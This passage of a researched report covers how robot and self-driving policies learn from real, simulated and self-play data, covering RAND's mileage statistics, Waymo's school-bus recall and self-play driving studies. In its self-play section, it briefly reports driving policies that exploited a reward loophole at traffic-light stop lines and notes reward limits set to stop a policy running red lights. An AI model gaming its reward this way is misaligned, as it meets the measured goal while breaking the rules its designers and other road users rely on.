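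Simulated data also covered situations missing from the real demonstrations. On cups and objects the humanoid hadn't handled in real training, adding matched simulated data raised success from 10% with real data alone to 80%. The researchers also removed all real demonstrations with a cup in the middle of the table, then tested the humanoid with the cup there. Adding the simulated data raised success from 43% to 100%. The arm improved less, from 33% to 50% on new objects and from 11% to 28% on new positions.

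The simulator didn't have to match the real scene perfectly, but the match mattered. When the simulated camera's view no longer roughly matched the real one, success fell from 67% to 56% on the arm's sink task and from 95% to 70% on the humanoid's cup task.

The weight α mattered even more. On the cup task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the policy did best when 99% of the training examples were simulated. If all the demonstrations are about equally long, each real one then gets half the weight of a simulated one. An even split, which gives each real demonstration 50 times the weight of a simulated one, did worse, perhaps because the policy was trained on the same 20 recordings too often. Raising α to 99.9% reduced success from 95% to 60%, no better than the 65% from real data alone. The real demonstrations therefore made a large difference even when they were only 1% of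 the training examples.

On a larger set of humanoid tasks, Maddukuri and colleagues kept 4,000 simulated demonstrations and raised the number of real ones from 40 to 400. More real data improved policies trained with or without simulated data, and those trained with simulated data still performed better at 400 real demonstrations. The experiment used far less real data than the thousands of hours in the largest collections, so it can't show whether the advantage would eventually vanish.

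### The 100,000-year data gap

The largest real robot datasets are small compared with the text used to train language models. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. When he wrote in August 2025, the largest reported robot dataset held about one year of experience. He concludes that at the current rate of collection, robots would need another 100,000 years to catch up.

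Goldberg doesn't explain the conversion, but it is easy to reconstruct for text. Sawtell-Rickson assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, where a token is a word or part of one. That makes 390 tokens a minute, or about 205 million in a year of nonstop reading. In 100,000 years, the reader would read about 20 trillion tokens, a plausible size for a large model's training text. Someone who reads for eight hours a day would need 300,000 years to read that much.

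The largest collections have grown since. Sawtell-Rickson puts the data for an open-source robot model from Nvidia at 40,000 hours, or 4.6 years, which reduces the ratio from 100,000 to about 22,000. Collecting the data is slow because people usually produce it by teleoperation, steering a robot by remote control. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data.

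Reading time is a poor unit for robot experience, however. Reading is a slow way to take in information, and people learn to use their hands from sight, touch and the movement of their own bodies. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay by the roboticist Eric Jang, cites estimates that the human senses receive about a billion bits per second, of which we consciously perceive only about ten. If a token holds ten bits, then 20 trillion tokens convert to very different lengths of time:

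| Way of converting 20 trillion tokens | Length of time |
|---|---|
| Reading at 300 words a minute | About 100,000 years |
| Conscious perception at 10 bits per second | About 630,000 years |
| Sensory input at a billion bits per second | About 2.3 days |

None of these figures measures how much experience a robot needs. The 2.3-day figure is far too low because most sensory input is repetitive, with each video frame nearly the same as the last. But a robot doesn't need to learn law or chemistry to load a dishwasher, so its data needn't match the time it would take to read a chatbot's training data. The comparison shows that robot data is scarce, but not how long the scarcity will last.

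*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a blog post written partly in reply to Goldberg, makes a different calculation. It assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens per second and sets a target of 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. One robot working nonstop would need about 6,300 years. The post multiplies this by ten for downtime and wasted data, and rounds up to 70,000 years. It then divides by 1,000 for the number of robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten for videos of people, which leaves 0.7 years.

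The division by 1,000 robots is sound as long as the robots do different things. The divisions for simulation and video are much less certain. The post bases its estimate for simulation on the ratio of simulated to human demonstrations in the study by Maddukuri and colleagues, and cuts it from 100 to 10 to be cautious. But that ratio describes the training mixture, not how many real demonstrations the simulated ones can replace. The runs with 40 to 400 real demonstrations bear on that number, but the post doesn't use them. If simulation and video can't teach a robot how to handle contact, the same 1,000 robots would need 70 years. The post raises this possibility and invites readers to change the numbers.

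### Robots that earn their data

Goldberg doesn't expect simulation or internet video to close the gap soon. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but recovering exact finger movements from a flat image is an unsolved problem. He proposes putting robots to work before they are generally capable and recording what they do. Developers would make these robots reliable enough for customers by combining machine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which uses separate modules for tasks such as planning a movement. Each module is based on geometry and physics and can be tested by itself.

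His main example outside driving is Ambi Robotics, which makes machines that sort parcels. Goldberg says that the company collected 22 years of robot data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. That comes to about seven seconds per package. The machines drop a package a few times an hour and a person helps out, so the data also include failures. (Goldberg co-founded the company, so he has an interest in this remedy.)

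At 5.5 years of data per year, Ambi would still need about 18,000 years to collect 100,000 years of data. The argument depends on collection growing as better robots attract more customers, who would supply more data. If developers collected one year of robot data in the first year and doubled that amount each year, their total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year.

Collecting varied data is harder than collecting a lot of it. A parcel robot handles many different packages but always does the same job in the same place. Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots need a broad range of tasks and surroundings, and hopes that companies can expand step by step into related skills, as Ambi did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them. Housework is very different from stacking packages, and nobody has yet shown that companies can get robots to do it this way.

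### The case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes the broadest argument for real data in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*. He argues that simulation, videos of people and hand-held grippers are compromises that can supplement real robot data but not replace it. He reasons that a policy can use what it learned in simulation only if it treats the simulated and real situations alike. More capable models are better at telling the two apart, so less of what they learn in simulation transfers to the real world. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this also hides information it could have used.

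The MolmoBot results don't fit this prediction well. The policy built on Molmo2-4B did much better with simulated data than MolmoBot-Pi0, which has an older and smaller vision-language model. But the two policies differ in more than capability, and neither had real robot data from which to learn how simulation differs from reality. The researchers also froze the image-processing part of both models, which is a mild form of the hiding Levine describes. A fair test would train models of increasing size on the same mixture of real and simulated data and check whether the larger ones gain less from the simulated part.

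One reader of the essay replied that what matters is how much real data a robot needs. A tennis player can learn most of the game from drills before facing real opponents. This seems right, and the experiments that mixed real and simulated data support it, since 20 real demonstrations were enough to make good use of 1,000 simulated ones.

Levine's explanation of why simulation works is compatible with this. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that synthetic experience lets a system rehearse and consider what would happen if it acted differently, but can't teach it anything new about the world. The knowledge in a physics simulator comes from the engineers who wrote it or, if the simulator is a learned model, from the recordings it was trained on. Likewise, the knowledge in an AI judge's labels comes from the people who built the judge or the data it was trained on.

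Patel asked why robots can't learn in simulators as pilots do. Levine answered that pilots pay attention to what will matter in a real aircraft because they know they will have to fly one, while a policy trained in a simulator only learns to do well in the simulator. He expects models with a strong foundation of real data to make much better use of simulation, as language models do with synthetic text. In May 2026, he told the podcast Automated that more capable robot models require an industrial effort as well as laboratory science. His company doesn't sell simulators or simulated data, and it has spent heavily on collecting real data.

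### Testing robots in simulation

Jang used to share this preference for real data. He spent three years on a successful robotics project that mostly avoided simulation. But by 2021 he had changed his mind, mainly because real trials are too slow once a robot starts to work and developers need to check whether each new version is better than the last.

If a robot succeeds about half the time, measuring its success rate to within about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 5,000 trials. At two minutes each, the trials take 167 hours, or about a month of working days, for one version of the policy. A general-purpose robot also has to succeed in many kitchens with many objects, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. A simulator can run the trials in parallel and reset itself. It can also produce new training data whenever developers change the robot's software,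 since old recordings may no longer match it.

This argument is more about testing than training, so Jang and Levine can both be right. A developer could train on real data and use simulation to discard the worst versions before testing the rest on hardware.

But results from simulated tests can also differ from results on a real robot. In the MolmoBot study, MolmoBot-Pi0 succeeded in 41.5% of simulated trials and π0.5 in 10.0%. On the real robot, the figures were 46.5% and 39.2%. The tasks weren't identical, but the simulator greatly exaggerated the difference, probably because π0.5 had learned from real camera images and had trouble with rendered ones. A team that tested only in simulation would also have kept adding object types long after the additions had stopped helping the real robot.

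Developers can correct such errors with a few real trials, just as a few human labels can correct an AI judge. The more closely the simulated outcomes track the real ones, the fewer real trials developers need.

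## What has autonomous driving shown about simulating rare events?

A few real trials can correct a simulator only if the outcome that matters occurs in them. A robot arm that drops one object in five will do so within an hour of testing, but a self-driving car can go for years without a fatal crash and still be more dangerous than a human driver. Developers have plenty of recorded driving, but very little of it shows the situations that determine whether a car is safe.

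### How many miles prove that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the RAND Corporation how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They compared the cars with human drivers in the US, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If F is the risk of a death per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is

(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ exp(−Fn)

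For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of finishing it without a death. If F is the human death rate per mile, that fleet's chance of driving n miles without a death is exp(−Fn). Setting this to 0.05 gives n = 3.0/F, or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to a passage from the RAND report quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers.

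Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Alphabet, has a much larger fleet. Its software passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that October, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. In February 2026, Waymo reported nearly 200 million driverless miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have an 11% chance of covering that distance without a death. At two million miles a week, Waymo should have reached 275 million by about the end of October 2026, or sooner if the fleet kept growing.

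But 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Showing that the cars are better than people takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, but chance alone would typically change the safer fleet's total by six or seven. The paper argues that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

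Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so human drivers would cause around 150 injuries in 200 million miles. That is enough to compare a fleet's injury rate with that of human drivers fairly precisely, so data is short only for the rarest outcomes.

One objection to RAND's calculation is that it treats the car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. A researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another mailing-list discussion, argues that nobody builds a car without many precautions, so test miles should be added to earlier evidence, which makes the requirement easier to meet. But Koopman, who has worked on the safety of automated vehicles for about 30 years, points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that most of Waymo's miles come from earlier versions of its software. If a new version behaves differently, the old miles are weak evidence of its safety,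 and no company can drive 275 million miles before every update.

### Good drivers don't show how to recover

Training has a similar problem. The recordings of human driving that a policy learns to imitate mostly show competent people driving in the middle of their lane. They contain few examples of a car that has drifted towards the kerb and has to get back. When the policy makes a small error, the car ends up in a slightly unfamiliar position, where the policy makes a larger error.

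Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong. If it can't recover from a mistake, it has a 45% chance of failing within a minute. The same mistakes hardly matter if it can recover from them.

In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a policy at Waymo on 30 million examples of expert driving, equal to about 60 days at the wheel. To make the task easier, they gave it a drawing of the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights and boxes for other road users, and let separate software handle the steering and braking. Pure imitation still failed. For instance, when a car was parked at the side of a narrow street, the policy would get stuck behind it or hit it.

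Imitation can also teach a policy the wrong cue. A human driver about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so a policy given the car's recent motion may learn to stop only when the car is already slowing. Such a policy never stops when it drives by itself, because nothing starts the braking. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples so that the policy had to rely on the sign.

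The researchers made up driving errors to teach the policy how to recover from them. A program took a recorded drive, moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth path from the original start through the displaced point to the original end, so the second half of the example shows how to return to the lane. Some of these paths ran into other cars or off the road. The researchers kept them because real recordings contain no crashes, and added a penalty whenever the car's predicted position overlapped with another object. They gave the made-up examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the policy wouldn't pick up a habit of swerving.

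The resulting policy drove a real car past other road users and through turns, stop signs and traffic lights. MolmoBot's developers used the same idea when they added noise to their planner's movements. In driving, the method needs no new knowledge of traffic, because returning to a lane is a matter of geometry. But it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the swerve, since they only repeat what they did in the recording. Bansal and colleagues expected merging and other highly interactive situations to require practice among simulated drivers.

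### What more driving data buys

By 2025, Waymo could train on about 310 times as much driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours, or about 51 years, of driving recorded by the company's human safety drivers. Its models used five seconds of traffic to predict the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, which can include the Waymo car.

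The prediction loss fell along a power law with more computing power, as it does for language models. With ten times the computing power, it was best to make the model about four times as large and the dataset two to three times as large. Larger training runs also produced better driving in closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions determine what it faces next. This was less predictable, because earlier research had suggested that good predictions and good driving often don't go together.

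For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because a driving model needs more data to learn the less common kinds of driving. If so, collecting more recordings or choosing them better would help more in driving than in language.

Even this dataset covers only 5.6 million miles. If the recordings are typical of the roads, an event that happens once in 10 million miles has a 57% chance of not appearing in them. Human drivers would average about 0.06 deaths over that distance. The researchers filtered the recordings for interesting and varied scenes, which helps with unusual situations but can't supply ones that the cars never met. The average loss also depends mostly on ordinary driving, so it can keep falling while the policy stays bad at something rare. The company that built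 the cars measured the driving improvements itself, in a simulator.

### Making danger common

In a simulator, engineers can put the car into dangerous situations constantly, instead of waiting for a test fleet to encounter them, and then correct the results for how rare those situations are in real driving.

Suppose another car cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one per million trips. A developer could simulate ordinary traffic until 100 crashes have happened, or make the cut-in happen on every other trip:

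| | Ordinary traffic | Concentrated on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with a cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Simulated trips | 100 million | 20,000 |
| Cut-ins | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crashes per million trips | 1 | 1 |

The weight is the probability of the cut-in on real roads divided by its probability in the simulator, here 0.0001/0.5. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The general formula for N simulated trips is

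crash rate = (1/N) × sum over crashes of (real probability / simulated probability)

Both estimates are based on 100 crashes, so both have a random error of about 10%, but the concentrated test needs 5,000 times fewer trips.

Nobody can list all the dangerous situations in real traffic in advance, because a crash usually takes an unlucky sequence of moves by several drivers. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in the *Nature* paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to find such sequences. Their algorithm removed moments irrelevant to safety from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so the simulated drivers learned which hostile manoeuvre to make and when. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary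 ones. If the same speedup applied to RAND's 275 million miles, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough.

The correction is only as accurate as the model of how people drive, which Feng, Sun and colleagues based on recordings of natural driving. If real drivers cut in three times as often as they do in the recordings, the estimated crash rate is three times too low, and more simulation won't correct it, just as more labels don't correct a bias that raters share. If the model gives a manoeuvre zero probability, its weight is zero, and crashes that depend on it are left out of the estimate. Simulated drivers in other cars also have to brake and swerve realistically once the danger has started, but recordings contain few examples of this because dangerous situations are rare.

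### Tornadoes and elephants

Developers need other sources of knowledge to simulate events that their fleet has never recorded. In *The Waymo World Model*, published in February 2026, Waymo announced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can show a tornado or an elephant on the road even though Waymo's cars have encountered too few of either to be useful. Waymo trained it further to generate the data that the car's sensors would record, including data from lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

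Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can change what the Waymo car does in a recorded drive, for example to see whether it could have safely gone ahead instead of yielding. They can move the other road users, alter the traffic lights or redraw the road. Or they can describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed there.

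The videos are a good source for what an elephant looks like, but a weaker one for what a lidar sensor would detect from it or how people in nearby cars would behave. Waymo generates the scene because it has few real examples, so it can't check the simulated lidar readings or behavior against many.

Waymo claims that its cars drive billions of miles in virtual worlds and master complex situations there before meeting them on public roads. Its announcement gives no measurement of how much the World Model improves their driving. A proper test would train or select the same software with and without the World Model and compare the two versions on real roads. Outsiders can't do this without Waymo's help, and no such independent test appears to be public.

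Generating a scene also doesn't guarantee that a car can handle it. One scene in the announcement shows a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a real road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo changed its operations that day and recalled its software in May. The announcement doesn't mention whether the company had used flood scenes to train or test the cars, so the simulation may have been inaccurate, or Waymo may never have used it for that purpose.

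### Stopped school buses

The best-documented failure involves a much more ordinary event, a school bus stopping. US school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off, and drivers have to stop and wait. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side while pupils were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Given how far the fleet drove each week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

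Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its December filing to recall 3,067 vehicles. The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove it on to clear the way.

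Engineers found the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, after validation that it described as successful. The company knew of 12 citations connected to the behaviour and no collisions.

The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 19 by late November, according to Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). In that email, NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at the times when children travel. Waymo declined. By late January the count was at least two dozen, including at least four since the November update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. An officer of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the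 Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

One of the later incidents went wrong in a different way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs it from video. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

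On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Missing scenes, wrong behaviour or weak tests?

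A lack of scenes with school buses is the least likely explanation. Stopped school buses are much more common than fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars encounter thousands of school buses a week, its safety chief told CBS News. If a fault shows up once in 1,000 encounters, about 3,000 encounters give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and the fleet could have had that many within weeks.

Some variants may still have been too rare in the data. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December Waymo worked with the Austin school district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was not sure its cars always recognised the signals. But Waymo collected the data after its fix had failed to end the violations, so this is stronger evidence about the later incidents than about the first ones.

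Waymo's account suggests the car behaved wrongly in a familiar scene. It recognised the bus and yielded to it, but then a rule against blocking traffic overrode the rule to stay put. Simulating a wider variety of buses wouldn't have fixed this, because someone had to decide which rule takes priority. Waymo settled that in its November fix.

This account can't explain every incident, though. Koopman writes that in many of the videos the cars didn't visibly stop or slow down, so they can't have stopped and then driven on. Atlanta's schools have recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Some of these may have happened before the August release that Waymo blames, though the count isn't broken down by date and all nine could have come after it. In the January incident, the car had stopped correctly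 and requested help, and the error was in the remote assistant's judgement. To catch that in simulation, Waymo would have had to simulate the assistant as well as the bus.

Whatever the cause, the tests before release didn't prevent it. The August software made an existing ability worse, and simulation should be well suited to finding such a change, because a developer can run the old and new versions through the same recorded bus encounters and look for cars that move too early. Either Waymo didn't run such a test, or the simulated encounters lacked whatever set off the behaviour, or the test found the problem and Waymo released the software anyway. The November fix passed validation too. Koopman concludes that Waymo's validation process can't be trusted. He also speculates that the faults became harder to remove because Waymo switched to a single learned system, trained to turn sensor input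 into driving, but the regulators' documents don't confirm this.

It is also unclear how the cars compare with human drivers. Waymo says its cars do better around school buses. Koopman calculates that 24 violations by about 200 cars in Austin come to 12 per 100 vehicles, compared with about one per 100 for human drivers. But a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and passes far more school buses than a private car does, so his comparison is too harsh by an unknown amount. A fair comparison would divide violations by the number of times a vehicle encounters a school bus.

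NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, asked Waymo for the number of encounters and for all the simulations and tests it had run on the problem, with their results. The answers would show whether a simulated bus ever kept its arm out long enough for a waiting car to start moving again. As of November 2026, NHTSA was still trying to determine what had caused the incidents after the fix. Waymo's eight months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation.

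## Can a system learn human driving conventions without human data?

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus, so a developer can program a penalty for driving on. No law specifies how large a gap to leave when merging or how long to wait for someone who hesitates at a junction. People learn these conventions from one another. A policy trained by self-play can become an excellent driver in simulation, but it practises only with copies of itself, so it has no human examples of these conventions to learn from.

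### Two safe rules, only one in use

Driving competently means reaching the destination without a crash. Driving conventions determine who yields to whom and how close is too close, and they depend on what other people actually do.

Suppose two cars reach an unmarked crossroads at the same moment, one to the right of the other. Drivers could all give way to the car on the right, or all to the car on the left. The two rules are equally safe as long as everyone follows the same one. In Germany, drivers give way to the car on the right.

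A policy trained by self-play might settle on giving way to cars from the left at unmarked intersections. It would never crash into its own copies, but German drivers give way to cars from the right. If a German driver comes from the policy's right, both cars drive on and may collide, and if the driver comes from its left, both wait. More self-play can't fix this, because a reward for arriving safely gives both rules the same score.

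The policy lacks only one bit of information, which a few recordings of people can supply. If drivers follow the rule 90% of the time, the majority behavior in nine recorded encounters will indicate the wrong rule less than once in 1,000 times. A developer who already knows the rule can write it into the reward instead, but this is harder for conventions that people follow but can't state.

### 1.6 billion kilometres without a human driver

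In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any recordings of human driving. In their simulator, Gigaflow, up to 150 road users share a map, and one neural network controls all of them, from pedestrians to lorries. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers report a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run costs less than $8,000.

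The policy then beat the best earlier results on three driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training on any of them. Researchers had trained or designed each of the previous best systems for one benchmark. On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team reviewed each collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

In a separate test, the researchers set all the simulated drivers to put safety first, and the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. But every simulated driver was a copy of the same policy, so the test shows how well the policy drives among others with the same habits.

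The paper describes the tests on recorded scenes as driving amidst human drivers, which is too generous. nuPlan and Waymax start the other cars where real ones were, but a formula controls them, speeding each car up towards a desired speed and slowing it as it approaches the car ahead. In Waymax the cars also follow the paths people drove. Cars controlled this way can keep a safe distance, but they don't negotiate who goes first as human drivers would.

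Human knowledge still entered the training through the simulator's design. The reward has nine parts, including one for staying aligned with the lane and penalties for harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. To keep the policy from relying on other drivers to behave well, the researchers gave each simulated driver random reward weights, so that some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. No red light lasts longer than ten seconds, because a policy that favors early arrival might otherwise learn to run the light.

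Such details are easy to get slightly wrong. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used Gigaflow's ideas to train policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to deploy one on the road. The policies got through junctions without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also did worse than Gigaflow's policy on CARLA and Waymax. The researchers list both scale and reward design as remaining challenges, so longer training might fix some of these faults.

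### Adding 30 minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) replaced most of this design work with a small amount of recorded driving. Their reward is just +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

They began by training a small model, the anchor, to imitate expert drivers who were steering Waymo's cars by hand. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play, with a penalty for departing from what the anchor would do:

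penalty = λ × average over situations of Σ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a))

Here τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy take action a, and λ is 0.075. The sum is a KL divergence, the measure that RLHF uses to keep an assistant close to its starting model. If the anchor gives way 90% of the time at a crossroads and the policy 50%, the sum is 0.37. If the policy gives way only 10% of the time, the sum is 1.76. When two rules earn the same reward, the penalty alone determines which one the policy favors.

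The policy practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the amount of human driving behind the anchor and tested each policy on 10,000 new scenes with recorded traffic. For comparison, they used SMART, a model that learns to drive by imitation:

| Human driving used | SMART: at-fault collisions | Self-play: at-fault collisions | Self-play: left the road | Self-play: reached the goal without incident |
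|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | – | – | – |

Half an hour of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions to a third of their level without human data, and adding more data made no detectable difference to collisions. But the overall success rate hardly changed, because the policy left the road more often. With only ten minutes of data, the policy did worse overall than with none.

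The collisions also became much milder. Without human data, 23.3% of the 213 at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With the penalty, 2.0% of 62 collisions did. In 10,000 scenes, severe collisions fell from about 50 to about one, which is the best evidence that the human data made the policy safer.

It also made the driving more considerate, as the policy kept larger distances, yielded at junctions and stopped cutting in. Its score on a benchmark of resemblance to human driving rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stayed level. SMART scored 0.755 with 52 days of data but had more collisions, so resembling human drivers on average doesn't guarantee safe driving.

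### What the factor of 2,500 counts

Cornelisse and colleagues say that their method needs 2,500 times less human data than comparable imitation learning. They get this figure by dividing the full Waymo dataset, 75,000 minutes of driving, by the 30 minutes that they used.

The figure excludes the recordings used to set up self-play. Up to 50,000 recorded scenes supplied the road maps, each road user's starting position, and its goal, which was the place where it ended up in the recording. At nine seconds each, the scenes add up to 125 hours, a tenth of the full dataset. That fraction overstates the method's use of human data, because start and end points contain far less information than a complete drive and are easier to collect. But the method does depend on the scenes, and their variety mattered more than the demonstrations did. With the 30-minute anchor and only ten scenes, the policy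 had at-fault collisions in 14% of tests, compared with 0.7% with 50,000 scenes.

### Traffic that couldn't react

In the main test, the other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the policy did. They could run into the back of the policy's car, so the researchers counted at-fault collisions separately. Recorded conversations have the same limitation when developers train assistants on them, because the recorded user can't react to what the assistant says.

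Replayed traffic probably exaggerates the benefit of human data. The policy trained without human data reached its goal in 3.8 seconds on average, while the one trained with it took 6.4. When a car reaches a junction early, the replayed drivers there are still responding to someone further back. Real drivers might have braked for the early car, though that wouldn't make its driving polite.

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies on 200 difficult scenes, both with recorded traffic and with cars that follow a formula and slow down for others. At-fault collisions were as follows:

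| Human driving used | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |

Human data helped less when the traffic could react, and the policy with three hours of it did about as well as the one with none. These results have margins of about 0.3 to 0.5 points. SMART, which used 52 days of data, had at-fault collisions in 2.7% of the difficult scenes with recorded traffic. Self-play therefore no longer had a clear lead on this measure, although SMART completed far fewer scenes without incident.

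Another experiment shows that a good score with recorded traffic can be misleading. Policies that trained directly against the recordings had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than any policy in the main comparison. When they shared the road with copies of themselves, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2%.

### A large model as the anchor

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh et al., 2025) had already combined self-play with an anchor, but its anchor was a large model trained on the full Waymo dataset. The large model takes the whole scene as input, whereas the policy observes only its surroundings. At every step, the policy receives a reward that rises with the probability the large model assigns to the policy's action, and a KL penalty for diverging from the large model's distribution over actions.

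Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty is large when the policy almost never does something that people often do, while Chang and colleagues' is large when the policy often does something that people almost never do.

SPACeR mainly reduces the computing power needed after training. Its policy has about 65,000 parameters, is up to 50 times smaller than the large imitation models, and simulates about 212 scenes a second, compared with 22.5 for those models. This matters because Chang and colleagues want to test other automated cars with simulated drivers, which takes enormous numbers of them. On the resemblance benchmark, SPACeR scored 0.741, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the anchor model.

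| | Gigaflow | Cornelisse and colleagues' method | SPACeR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving imitated | None | 30 minutes | About 52 days, by the large model |
| Main source of conventions | Reward terms and randomised drivers | A small imitation model | A large imitation model |
| Simulated steps | 1 trillion | 20 billion | 1 billion |
| Main saving | Recordings of human driving | Demonstrations and reward design | Computing power after training |

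*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained policies to drive from camera images without human trajectories, to show how far self-play can go alone. But the paper predicts that the most capable real-world policies will use both self-play and human driving data.

### Cooking with real partners

None of these driving results involved a person who could respond to the policy, but experiments with the video game Overcooked did. In the game, two cooks in a shared kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both earn the same points.

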